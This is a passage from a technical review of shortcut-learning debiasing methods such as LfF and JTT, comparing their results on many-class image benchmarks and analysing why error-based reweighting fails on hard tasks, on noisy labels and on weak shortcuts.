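However, the fixed features don't fully explain why LfF and JTT fail on watermarks. With the same features, watermark augmentation cut the loss in accuracy from 25.4 to 5.8 points, so a last layer can learn to largely ignore the watermark. But augmentation adds images with watermarks on all kinds of objects, while LfF and JTT can only reweight existing images, and few images outside the carton class may have a similar watermark.

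### Whole networks on 9, 17 and 60 classes

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained whole networks instead. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, three of which have many classes:

- ImageNetBG uses the nine classes of ImageNet-9. The 183,006 training images are ordinary photographs, and the 4,050 test images have random backgrounds.
- Living17 has 17 classes of living things. The test images show subclasses that do not occur in training.
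- NICO++ has 60 classes of objects in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. If a combination of class and context had fewer than 75 images, Yang and colleagues removed it from training and used it only for validation and testing.

Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet for ImageNetBG and NICO++ but trained from scratch for Living17. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and ran the best one three times. In their main comparison, they used no group labels, even for tuning. They chose the settings with the highest worst-class accuracy, which is the validation accuracy on the class the model classifies least accurately and requires only class labels.

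| Dataset | Classes | Test measure | ERM | LfF | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 9 | Worst class | 76.8 ± 0.9% | 70.1 ± 1.4% | 77.0 ± 0.4% |
| Living17 | 17 | Worst class | 27.7 ± 1.1% | 26.4 ± 1.3% | 28.3 ± 1.1% |
| NICO++ | 60 | Worst group | 35.0 ± 4.1% | 28.8 ± 2.0% | 30.6 ± 2.3% |

The clearest failure is LfF's on ImageNetBG, where it scored 6.7 points below ERM with little variation between runs. Poor tuning doesn't seem to be the reason. When Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-class accuracy on the test set itself, the most favourable choice possible, LfF still scored 76.7% on the worst class and ERM 81.0%. LfF's average accuracy was also lower, at 85.3% compared with 88.4%. JTT was close to ERM on both measures, with 80.5% on the worst class and 87.2% on average.

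On Living17, the differences between LfF, JTT and ERM are too small to mean anything. Another method in the comparison draws equally many images from each class, which should change almost nothing because all Living17 classes are the same size. Yet it scored 31.4%, 3.7 points above ERM, and LfF and JTT both differ from ERM by much less than that.

### Is JTT really worse than ordinary training on NICO++?

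A many-class version of Waterbirds would settle the question, and NICO++ comes closest to one because it has both class and context labels. In the main comparison, JTT scored 4.4 points below ERM and LfF scored 6.2 points below ERM. But the worst-group score on NICO++ is extremely noisy.

First, it is the lowest of about 350 measured accuracies. Each group has at most 50 test images, so if a classifier were truly 80% accurate on every group, each measurement would have this standard error:

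$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}\approx 5.7\ \text{percentage points}$$

The lowest of 350 such measurements is typically about 2.9 standard errors below the true value. Chance alone would therefore put the worst group almost 17 points below the average, even though the classifier had no weak group.

Second, some groups must have fewer than 50 test images. For example, class reweighting scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images because a quarter of 50 is not a whole number. In a very small group, one image can change the score by several points.

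Other results in *Change is Hard* suggest that JTT's deficit isn't real. When settings were chosen by worst-group test accuracy, JTT scored 40.0% on NICO++, ahead of ERM's 37.6%, although LfF was still behind at 30.4%. Yang and colleagues also repeated the comparison between ERM and JTT with 11 sets of pretrained weights for ResNet-50 and vision transformers. The next table shows how often JTT did better or worse and the mean scores over the 11 networks.

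| How settings were chosen | JTT higher | Equal | JTT lower | Mean for ERM | Mean for JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group validation accuracy | 8 | 3 | 0 | 35.4% | 39.9% |
| Worst-class validation accuracy | 4 | 6 | 1 | 38.1% | 38.6% |

JTT did worse only with a ResNet-50 pretrained on the standard ImageNet labels and tuned by worst-class accuracy, which is the set-up of the main comparison. It was never worse when group labels were available for tuning. These counts aren't strong evidence that JTT helps either. ERM's mean was lower when it was tuned with group labels, which is hard to explain except as noise.

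The choice of pretrained weights mattered more than the choice between ERM and JTT. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels, ERM scored 20.0% or 33.3%, depending on which of two rules Yang and colleagues used to choose its settings. With the same type of network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, both methods scored 50.0% under either rule.

Group labels didn't help last-layer retraining (DFR) on NICO++. DFR averaged 22.5% over the same 11 networks when it balanced the validation data by group and 34.0% when it balanced them only by class. It had at most 25 validation images per group, which may have been too few to balance hundreds of groups. Having group labels therefore doesn't explain why any method beat JTT on this dataset.

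### Are these datasets about shortcuts?

The results also say less about shortcuts than the number of classes might suggest. Yang and colleagues measured how closely an attribute *A*, such as the background or context, is linked to the class *Y*:

$$\text{normalised mutual information}=\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

*H* measures how varied each label is, and *I* measures how much information one label gives about the other. The result is 0 if the labels are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and only 0.04 for NICO++. Grass in a NICO++ photograph gives very little information about which of the 60 objects is in it, so the context is of little use to a first network as a shortcut.

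A bigger problem is that all three datasets, like Spawrious, test networks on backgrounds, subclasses, or combinations of class and context that are missing from training, so LfF and JTT can't up-weight them. Yang and colleagues found that hardly any of the 20 methods improved on ERM under these conditions. Balancing the data while training either the features or the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average. Missing groups could therefore explain the weak results just as well as the number of classes.

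JTT's tuning range may also have hurt its accuracy. In this benchmark, the identification model trained for 20% to 80% of the total steps, which on CelebA meant at least two epochs, whereas Liu and colleagues used one. JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 48.3%, compared with 57.6% for ERM, so JTT could do badly in this set-up even with two classes. On NICO++, the identification model trained for at least six epochs, starting from a network that could already recognise many objects. By then it may have fitted many of the images that JTT relies on it to misclassify.

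The rule for choosing settings probably mattered less than on the small benchmarks. On CelebA, choosing by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.6 points compared with the best choice, and choosing by worst-class accuracy lowered it by 5.0. On NICO++, the drops were 7.1 and 5.3 points, averaged over the methods. Average accuracy is less misleading on NICO++, perhaps because no single context dominates the training data.

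### Texture bias and natural contexts

Two further comparisons include LfF but not JTT. The first uses 9-Class ImageNet, a different selection of images from the similarly named ImageNet-9. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* describes it as 42 ImageNet classes merged into nine. The dataset appeared in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), which focuses on texture as the shortcut.

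Nobody has labelled the textures, so that paper uses an algorithm to cluster the images by texture. It then approximates unbiased accuracy by giving extra weight to unusual combinations of texture and class. The approximation may not be very sensitive. BagNet18, a network designed to rely on small local patterns, scored 67.7% on the ordinary test and 65.9% on the supposedly unbiased one. If texture were a strong shortcut in this dataset and the clusters captured it well, BagNet18 should have lost far more than two points.

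The paper also tests networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of web images that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 gets wrong. It treats better accuracy on these images as an indirect sign that a network has learned more than shortcuts. This measure has the same weakness as JTT's error set, since an image can be hard for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) lists accuracies of 94.0% for ERM and 91.2% for LfF, taken from earlier work, on test images with the same texture bias as the training data. LfF is therefore less accurate on typical images, but these results don't measure its accuracy on images with unusual textures.

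The second comparison uses NICO, an earlier dataset of objects in natural contexts. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) reports 34.6% accuracy for LfF on an unbiased test set, and 40.2% after adding its own method to LfF. LfF therefore left room for improvement, but we can't tell from these figures whether it did better or worse than ERM.

### Visual question answering with 1,833 answers

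Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested LfF on an artificial dataset and on a much larger task with real photographs. They did not test JTT.

Biased MNIST is an artificial dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties are linked to the digit, including its colour, its position, the background colour, and the shapes in the other cells. Each property has ten possible values and takes the value linked to the digit in 70% of the training images. Each link is much weaker than the one in Colored MNIST, but there are seven. If they are independent, only about 8% of the images have the linked value for all seven properties.

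The natural task uses GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. A network receives a photograph and a question, such as what colour a bag is, and chooses from 1,833 answers. For each kind of question and object, the test divides the answers into common and rare ones. The score is the mean of the accuracy on common answers and the accuracy on rare ones, so a network can't do well just by guessing the usual answer.

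Shrestha and colleagues chose settings by unbiased accuracy on a validation set, which requires some grouping of the validation data. For GQA, they used only 10% of the training data to search for settings, to save computation, then trained on all of it. The Biased MNIST scores are averages over three runs, but the GQA and CelebA scores come from single runs. The group DRO scores on the first two datasets are averages over several ways of defining the groups.

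| Dataset | Classes | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 10 | 42.0% | 56.6% | 27.2% |
| GQA | 1,833 | 44.8% | 45.1% | 26.4% |
| CelebA | 2 | 80.3% | 77.8% | 88.5% |

LfF outperforms ERM by 14.6 points on Biased MNIST and by 0.3 points on GQA. With a single run, a 0.3-point difference is no evidence of an improvement. Improvement on GQA was possible, since spectral decoupling, which also trains without group labels, reached 46.9%.

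The two tasks differ in much more than the number of classes. GQA also involves language, so a network can pick up shortcuts from the wording of a question without looking at the image. The network used for GQA is also of a different type, and nobody knows all the shortcuts in the data. The comparison shows that a large gain on artificial images need not carry over to natural ones, but we can't tell from it which difference is responsible.

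LfF did much better than group DRO on GQA, but mainly because group DRO did so badly. Its score depended on how Shrestha and colleagues defined the groups:

| Groups given to group DRO | Number of groups | Accuracy on GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Common or rare answer | 2 | 46.9% |
| Type of question | 115 | 10.8% |
| Answer | 1,833 | 28.6% |
| Type of question and main object | 133,328 | 19.4% |

Group DRO scored 1.8 points higher than LfF with two broad groups, but fell far below ERM with 115 or more. Shrestha and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on methods that don't need group labels, partly because methods with group labels did worse in realistic settings. The GQA result supports a weaker conclusion about LfF, which avoided the damage caused by dividing the data into many fine groups but didn't clearly improve on ERM.

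In Shrestha and colleagues' CelebA experiment, LfF also improved accuracy on the worst group but made it much worse on the others. With the standard value of *q* = 0.7, LfF got 86% of blond men right but did poorly on the other three groups. Its unbiased accuracy was highest with *q* = 0.1, but still below ERM's.

### Results by type of failure

The table sorts the many-class results by outcome. For ImageNet, it shows accuracy on the watermarked images, because the number of correctly classified images differed most on that test.

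| Outcome | Dataset | Classes | Measure | ERM | LfF | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below ordinary training | ImageNetBG | 9 | Worst class | 76.8% | 70.1% | – |
| Below ordinary training | 9-Class ImageNet | 9 | Average on typical images | 94.0% | 91.2% | – |
| Below ordinary training, but noisy | NICO++ | 60 | Worst group | 35.0% | 28.8% | 30.6% |
| Below a method with group labels, by 1.8 points in one run | GQA | 1,833 | Mean of common and rare answers | 44.8% | 45.1% | – |
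| No clear difference from ordinary training | ImageNetBG | 9 | Worst class | 76.8% | – | 77.0% |
| No clear difference from ordinary training | Living17 | 17 | Worst class | 27.7% | 26.4% | 28.3% |
| Little difference, last layer only | ImageNet-W | 1,000 | Average with watermark | 51.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

In none of these results did the worst-group score rise while average accuracy fell sharply. On ImageNetBG, LfF lowered both average accuracy and worst-class accuracy.

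Three of the five studies that supplied scores for LfF or JTT, those on ImageNet, 9-Class ImageNet and NICO, also introduced their own methods. Researchers promoting a new method have less reason to tune older ones carefully. Yang and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues were comparing existing methods, so LfF's loss on ImageNetBG, the clearest in the table, comes from researchers who weren't promoting a rival method.

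Four of the six datasets in the table have no shortcut labels: ImageNet, ImageNetBG, Living17 and 9-Class ImageNet. GQA can be divided into groups in several ways, with very different results. Only NICO++ has a worst-group score for combinations of class and context, and some of those combinations have no training images.

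## Why do a model's mistakes stop pointing to the neglected group on hard tasks?

A first model's mistakes point to the neglected group only if the model gets that group wrong much more often than everything else. On a harder task, this difference can shrink because the model makes more mistakes on ordinary images and, if the shortcut takes a while to learn, starts to get some of the neglected group right.

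### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a neglected group makes up 5% of the training images and that JTT's identification model misclassifies 60% of it. On an easy task, the model also misclassifies 1% of the majority, meaning the other 95% of the images. On a hard task, it misclassifies 25% of the majority. If *a* is the group's share of the training data, *r* its error rate and *m* the majority's error rate, then:

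$$\text{group's share of the error set}=\frac{a\,r}{a\,r+(1-a)\,m}$$

JTT then repeats every image in the error set λ times, which gives the group this share of the final model's training data:

$$\text{group's share of the training weight}=\frac{a+(\lambda-1)\,a\,r}{1+(\lambda-1)\,[\,a\,r+(1-a)\,m\,]}$$

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the neglected group | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate on the majority | 1% | 25% |
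| Size of the error set, as a share of the training data | 4% | 27% |
| Group's share of the error set | 76% | 11% |
| Enrichment | 15 | 2.2 |
| Group's share of the training weight, λ = 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Misclassified majority images' share of the training weight, λ = 20 | 11% | 78% |
| Group's share of the training weight, λ = 100 | 62% | 11% |

On the hard task, JTT still doubles the group's weight from 5% to 10%, but ordinary hard images get 78% of the weight. Increasing λ makes the training data more like the error set, so it can't raise the group's share above 11%.

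Both columns are close to real cases. Liu and colleagues measured an enrichment of about 15 for the worst group on Waterbirds and 2.2 on MultiNLI. An error rate of 25% is also realistic for a large image dataset, since a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's validation images.

Extra weight on ordinary hard images isn't necessarily harmful if their labels are correct. On SpuCoAnimals, JTT had the highest average accuracy of the eight methods that Joshi and colleagues compared. But upweighting these images leaves a smaller share of the weight for the neglected group, which JTT is designed to help.

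### What else ends up in the error set

Similar classes cause ordinary mistakes. A task with more classes is more likely to have some that look alike, and a first model that confuses two of them will put images of both in the error set, whatever the background. In Nam and colleagues' tests, a model trained in the ordinary way misclassified a fifth of the objects in Corrupted CIFAR-10 even when the training data contained no shortcut.

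The first model can misclassify unusual images even if they are bias-aligned. In SpuCoAnimals, big dogs usually appear outdoors, so a big dog on a road counts as bias-aligned. But Joshi and colleagues found that 9,222 of the 10,000 training images of big dogs outdoors show the dog on grass, and only 44 show it on a road. A model that has learned to associate big dogs with grass may well get the road images wrong.

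Some labels are also questionable or wrong. SpuCoAnimals counts the bustard as a waterbird, although bustards live on dry, open land. Some of the 500 "waterbirds on land" that JTT is supposed to find are therefore probably landbirds.

JTT gives all these images the same weight as the neglected group. LfF's weight also depends on the debiased model, which reduces the problem slightly. Suppose both of LfF's networks give a wrong label a probability of 0.05. The image's weight is then 0.5, compared with 0.71 for a bias-conflicting image whose label gets a probability of 0.05 from the biased model and 0.30 from the debiased one. But the debiased model is further from fitting the wrong label, so the mislabelled image's gradient is 0.48, almost the same as the bias-conflicting image's 0.50. A bias-aligned image with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 has a gradient of only 0.009. The mislabelled image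 therefore has about 55 times as much influence as the bias-aligned one, compared with about five times under ordinary training.

### Tests with wrong labels

*Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) tested LfF and JTT on biased data with some wrong labels. It replaced a fixed share of the labels with classes drawn at random. Since the draw sometimes picks the correct class, replacing 10% of the labels in a ten-class dataset makes about 9% of them wrong.

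Wrong labels can far outnumber bias-conflicting images. One version of Colored MNIST has 54,000 training images. If 1% are bias-conflicting and 10% of labels are replaced, there are 540 bias-conflicting images and about 4,900 wrong labels. Even with an ideal identification model that relied only on colour, about nine out of ten images in the error set would have the wrong label.

The next table shows accuracy on unbiased test data, averaged over three runs. Ahn and Yun tuned all methods on validation data with the same bias and the same kind of label errors, so JTT had no group labels for tuning.

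| Dataset | Bias-conflicting images | Labels replaced | ERM | LfF | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 10% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 63.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 50% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 77.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 25.4% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 50% | 31.9% | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| BAR | Not stated | 10% | 54.4% | 53.6% | 55.7% |
| BFFHQ | Not stated | 10% | 71.4% | 54.4% | 70.2% |

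LfF does badly on Colored MNIST, the dataset that suited it best when the labels were clean. With 1% bias-conflicting images, it led ordinary training by 24 points in Nam and colleagues' tests, but with wrong labels it trails by nine. On BFFHQ it is only slightly better than guessing between the two classes. (This version's task is to recognise gender, with age as the shortcut. Lee and colleagues used the reverse.) Wrong labels may not explain the whole BFFHQ gap, because LfF also trailed ordinary training in most of Lee and colleagues' tests with clean labels.

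JTT's results are more mixed. On Colored MNIST it beats ordinary training by 24 points, even though most images in its error set are probably mislabelled. This is possibly because a wrong label on a bias-aligned digit contradicts both its colour and its shape. Repeating such images weakens both features, while repeating correctly labelled bias-conflicting images favours shape. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the objects are hard to recognise, JTT does worse than ordinary training, by seven points in the noisier setting.

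Ahn and Yun also added wrong labels to Waterbirds, using the settings from JTT's published code. As the noise increased, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. This may be because the wrong labels place many landbirds in the group JTT is meant to help, waterbirds on land. If 5% of the labels were wrong, about 175 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird", more than three times the number of real waterbirds on land.

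Removing wrong labels first can also remove the neglected group, because the usual cleaning methods also look for images that a network finds hard to learn. When Ahn and Yun ran several of these methods on biased data, the number of wrong labels dropped from almost 5,000 to nearly zero, but the methods also discarded the bias-conflicting images. When they gave the true bias-conflicting images 50 times the usual weight, the methods could remove wrong labels without losing those images, but in practice nobody knows which images to give the extra weight.

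Generalized cross-entropy (GCE), which also came from work on mislabeled data, has the same problem. A network trained with GCE alone scored 19.5% on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, half the score of a network trained the ordinary way.

Ahn and Yun's own method avoids the given label when it selects images. It uses the entropy of the first model's prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is:

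$$H(x)=-\sum_{c}p_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

Here *p_c(x)* is the probability that the model gives to class *c* for image *x*. A first model that relies on colour is confident about a bias-aligned digit, whether or not its label is correct. The method trains its first model only on images that are probably bias-aligned and correctly labelled, then samples images in proportion to their entropy and trains with GCE. It reached 91.8% on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it reached only 26.1%, less than a percentage point above ordinary training. A first model is also uncertain about images from similar classes, so entropy can help with wrong labels but not with images that are simply hard to classify.

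Even a small share of wrong labels can break LfF. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports a test on a version of Colored MNIST with 1% random labels, a rate it describes as typical of common datasets. LfF's accuracy peaked at the very start, before the rare images had gained noticeably more weight. Training then collapsed and never recovered, while the other methods tested coped with the noise. The network was a ResNet-18, which normally includes batch normalisation, so this collapse probably has a different cause from the one Do and colleagues saw in networks without it.

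### GCE with many classes

LfF may also have a problem when there are many classes. An untrained classifier gives each of *K* classes a probability of about 1/*K*. GCE multiplies the ordinary gradient by *p^q*, so this factor is about *K^−q* at the start of training. The next table gives this factor for LfF's usual *q* of 0.7. The gradients are with respect to the network's score for the correct class, and the last column compares the largest gradient GCE can give an image with the gradient at the start.

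| Classes | Initial *p* | Factor *p^q* | Gradient under cross-entropy | Gradient under GCE | Largest GCE gradient relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.03 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 8 times |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 40 times |

These figures follow from the formula and are not experimental results. With 1,000 classes, GCE makes the first updates about 126 times smaller than cross-entropy does. This slowdown alone may not matter much, because it affects all images equally at first. A higher learning rate would compensate for it, and so would an optimiser that rescales updates by their recent size.

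The difference in influence between images is probably more important. With two classes, every image starts close to the point where GCE gives it the most influence. With 1,000 classes, an image whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.41 has 40 times as much influence as one still at 0.001. This gives a large advantage to whatever the biased model learns first, which could be the shortcut but could just as well be a few visually distinctive classes. In the second case, the biased model would have a high loss on all the other classes, and LfF would give their images a high weight.

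A lower *q* would reduce the effect. With 1,000 classes, *q* would need to be about 0.23 to give the same initial factor as with ten classes and *q* = 0.7. But lowering *q* also makes GCE more like cross-entropy, and LfF hardly works with cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed GCE in 2018 after finding that mean absolute error worked poorly with deep networks. With *q* = 1, GCE equals mean absolute error up to a constant factor, and the initial gradient factor for 1,000 classes falls to 0.001.

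Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiment doesn't settle whether this matters in practice, because it trained only the last layer.

### Shortcuts that take longer to learn

In the cases so far, the neglected group's error rate stayed high, but the first model also made many mistakes on other images. The first model may also get much of the neglected group right. Joshi and colleagues tested this with the two versions of SpuCoSun. In the fast version, each class has one kind of object as its shortcut (golf balls, watermelons, bagels or barrels). In the slow version, each class has three, such as basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls for recreational places. The images are otherwise identical. A network takes longer to learn the more varied shortcut, but still learns it before it learns the type of place.

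| Method | Slow version, worst group | Slow version, average | Fast version, worst group | Fast version, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.3% | 96.0% | 21.9% | 96.7% |
| JTT | 55.8% | 88.8% | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| SPARE | 62.2% | 80.3% | 66.3% | 79.1% |
| EIIL | 65.9% | 76.1% | 64.4% | 79.0% |
| Group balancing | 69.9% | 79.1% | 64.4% | 78.1% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 78.2% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
| PDE | 67.6% | 77.7% | 66.0% | 77.4% |

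The fast shortcut does more harm under ordinary training, but JTT corrects it better. JTT's worst-group accuracy is 7.7 points higher on the fast version, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. The gap between JTT and the best method that uses training group labels is 14.1 points on the slow version and 2.5 points on the fast version. About a third of this narrowing occurs because the best score with group labels is four points lower on the fast version.

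Joshi and colleagues explain that if a shortcut takes longer to learn, the first model relies partly on the real features even early in training. It then correctly classifies some bias-conflicting images, where the shortcut suggests the wrong label, and JTT treats them as part of the majority. Their chart shows that the methods that infer groups assigned a large fraction of the rare-group images to the majority on the version of the dataset with the slower-to-learn shortcut.

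In the illustrative calculation, if the identification model misclassified only 20% of the neglected group and 1% of the majority, the group would still make up 51% of the error set. With λ = 20, however, it would get 18% of the training weight, about half of what it gets when the model misclassifies 60% of the group. Raising λ to 100 would bring the share back to 35%, but all of the group's extra weight would go to the same misclassified fifth of its examples.

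Slow shortcuts don't affect every method that infers groups. EIIL's worst-group accuracy was slightly higher on the slow version, though the difference is within the variation between runs. SPARE's accuracy was four points lower on the slow version with a ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it was 86.1% on the slow version and 84.7% on the fast one. So the problem depends on both the shortcut and the network's features.

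*Complexity Matters* examines the same problem with artificial data, in which the complexity of the shortcut and the real feature can be set exactly. Each input is a list of values that are either +1 or −1. The shortcut and the real feature are functions of different values in the list, and both functions belong to one of two families:

- **Parity:** the product of all the values. Knowing some of the values reveals nothing about the product, so a network can't approach the answer gradually.
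- **Staircase:** the sign of a sum such as *x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃*. A network can learn it one term at a time, and each term helps with the next.

With parity functions, the network learned a simple shortcut well before a complex real feature, and JTT found the minority, but with staircase functions the network learned parts of both features at the same time. The paper argues that staircases are closer to real images, because networks also build up complex visual features from simpler ones.

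The paper used the Jaccard score to measure how well the error set matched the true minority. This score is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For JTT and SPARE, the highest score stayed below 0.5 on the staircase data and on a difficult dataset in which each image combined two pictures, one for the shortcut and one for the real feature. Up-weighting the inferred examples did not improve worst-group accuracy.

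The low Jaccard score is weaker evidence than it seems, because JTT worked well on Waterbirds, where the figures in Just Train Twice imply a score of only about 0.3 for all bias-conflicting images. In the illustrative calculation, the score is 0.50 for the easy task and 0.10 for the hard one. The lack of any improvement in worst-group accuracy is stronger evidence.

The paper's theory also suggests why the strength of the shortcut matters. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the shortcut agrees with the label for a share *c* of the examples. A network that has learned only the shortcut gives the correct class a probability of *c* when the two agree and 1 − *c* when they disagree. Its remaining error is 1 − *c* on the first part of the data and *c* on the second, or 2*c*(1 − *c*) on average. Without a shortcut, the network would start with an error of ½. The gradient that drives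 it to learn the real feature therefore changes by this factor:

$$\frac{2c(1-c)}{1/2}=4c(1-c)$$

With *c* = 0.99, the factor is 0.04, so the shortcut almost stops the network from learning the real feature for a while. The factor rises to 0.36 with *c* = 0.9 and to 0.96 with *c* = 0.6. A weak shortcut hardly delays learning of the real feature, so the network's mistakes point to the neglected group only briefly.

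### Weak and rare shortcuts

If real shortcuts are usually weaker than those in the benchmarks, this problem should be common. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that they are. (The paper has also appeared as *Towards Real-world Debiasing*.) They distinguish how strongly a shortcut value is linked to the label from how many examples have a strongly linked value:

$$\text{magnitude}(s)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y),\,P(Y\mid S=s)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{prevalence}=\sum_{s:\ \text{magnitude}(s)>\theta}P(S=s)$$

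*Y* is the class, *S* is the shortcut, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The magnitude is zero if a shortcut value gives no information about the class. The prevalence is the share of examples whose shortcut value has a magnitude above a threshold θ.

In the usual benchmarks, every example has a strongly linked value, so the prevalence is 100%. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of only 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs. It was 15% for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a table of criminal offenders and their risk scores from a commercial algorithm.

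They also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence. With two classes and two shortcut values, both values can be strongly linked to a class only if the shortcut values occur in similar proportions to the classes. If one value appears in a share *p* of the data and raises the probability of its class by some amount, the other value raises the probability of its own class by only *p*/(1 − *p*) times that amount, or about one nineteenth when *p* is 5%.

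The claim about real data is based on only a few datasets, and Kuang and colleagues chose one pair of attributes in each. Some of these datasets, including COMPAS, contain no images. The researchers' plot of gender and heavy make-up in CelebA shows the same pattern as the benchmarks. Real biases can therefore be strong and common, but the examples show that they don't have to be.

To see how this affects LfF, Kuang and colleagues varied how closely classes were linked to colours in Colored MNIST and to types of damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes. Each colour or type of damage predicts its class with 98% probability in the strong setting and 50% in the weak setting. In the rare setting, only one colour or type of damage is linked to a class, again with 98% probability. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test data, with the last column showing LfF with their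 proposed change, Debias in Destruction (DiD).

| Dataset | Shortcut in training data | ERM | LfF | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Strong | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Weak | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Rare | 89.8% | 63.4% | 89.1% |
| Colored MNIST | None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Strong | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Weak | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.8% |
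| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Rare | 65.1% | 54.2% | 63.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | None | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

LfF beats ordinary training only when the shortcut is strong. On Colored MNIST, even a rare shortcut hurts ordinary training, which gets 99.3% of the bias-aligned digits right but 85.2% of the bias-conflicting ones. In the same setting, LfF gets only 58.0% of the bias-conflicting digits right, and its average accuracy is 26 points lower than ordinary training's. Kuang and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers, so better tuning might narrow this gap.

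Their explanation is that most images in the rare setting are bias-neutral, meaning that their colour has no strong link to any digit. The biased model can only learn to classify these images by recognising the digit. Once it does, the loss on these images is low and LfF gives them little weight, although they are the best examples for learning digits without colour. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that LfF neglected the bias-neutral images. The images that keep a high weight are probably the ones that are hard to recognise, whatever the reason.

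The number of classes doesn't determine the outcome here either. Learning from Failure reached 51.7% accuracy on a strongly biased subset of NICO, compared with 42.6% for ordinary training. The subset contains natural photographs of ten kinds of animal, each shown much more often in some surroundings than in others.

DiD tries to stop the biased model from learning the target by damaging the feature that defines the class in that model's training images. For most image datasets, it cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape but leaves colours and textures largely intact. For CelebA, where the class is hair colour, it converts the images to greyscale. The debiased model still trains on the original images.

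In the table, DiD removes most of the harm that LfF does in the weak and rare settings, but LfF with DiD still doesn't beat ordinary training there. DiD's success also depends on how it damages the images. In the rare setting on Corrupted CIFAR-10, patches eight pixels wide raised LfF's accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%. With patches of two, four or 16 pixels, it stayed between 53.7% and 55.4%.

Kuang and colleagues did not test JTT in the weak and rare settings. On CelebA, adding DiD raised JTT's worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6% and its average accuracy from 80.5% to 86.9%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 65.3% to 82.7%. In a further test, adding DiD meant that the error set contained a larger share of the worst group, and that the worst group made up a larger share of the error set.

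DiD can be used without knowing the shortcut, but the user must know which feature defines the class and how to destroy that feature without destroying the shortcut. Shuffling patches works for digits on a coloured background. In SpuCoSun, the shortcut is an object with a recognisable shape, so shuffling would probably damage it as well as the scene.

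## What happens when images contain several shortcuts at once?

When images contain two shortcuts, LfF and JTT make a classifier more accurate on images where both are misleading, but can make it less accurate on images where only one is. The main evidence comes from UrbanCars, a dataset that Li and colleagues built to study this problem.

### UrbanCars and its three gaps

Each UrbanCars image shows a car in the middle of a scene, with a second object pasted to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background and the second object are both shortcuts. Urban cars usually appear in places such as alleys, next to objects such as fire hydrants. Country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, next to animals such as cows.

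Each shortcut matches the car's class in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the images (0.95 × 0.95), only the background is unusual in 4.75%, only the object is unusual in another 4.75%, and both are unusual in 0.25%. Each of the two classes has 4,000 training images, so both shortcuts point to the wrong class in 20 images in total. The test set has 125 images for each of the eight groups.

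Worst-group accuracy is a poor guide here because the worst group is usually one in which both shortcuts mislead. It can rise even if the classifier gets worse at handling one of them. Li and colleagues therefore measure three gaps, each of which compares the average accuracy with the accuracy *A* on one kind of image:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{background gap}&=A_{\text{average}}-A_{\text{only background unusual}}\\ \text{object gap}&=A_{\text{average}}-A_{\text{only object unusual}}\\ \text{combined gap}&=A_{\text{average}}-A_{\text{both unusual}}\end{aligned}$$

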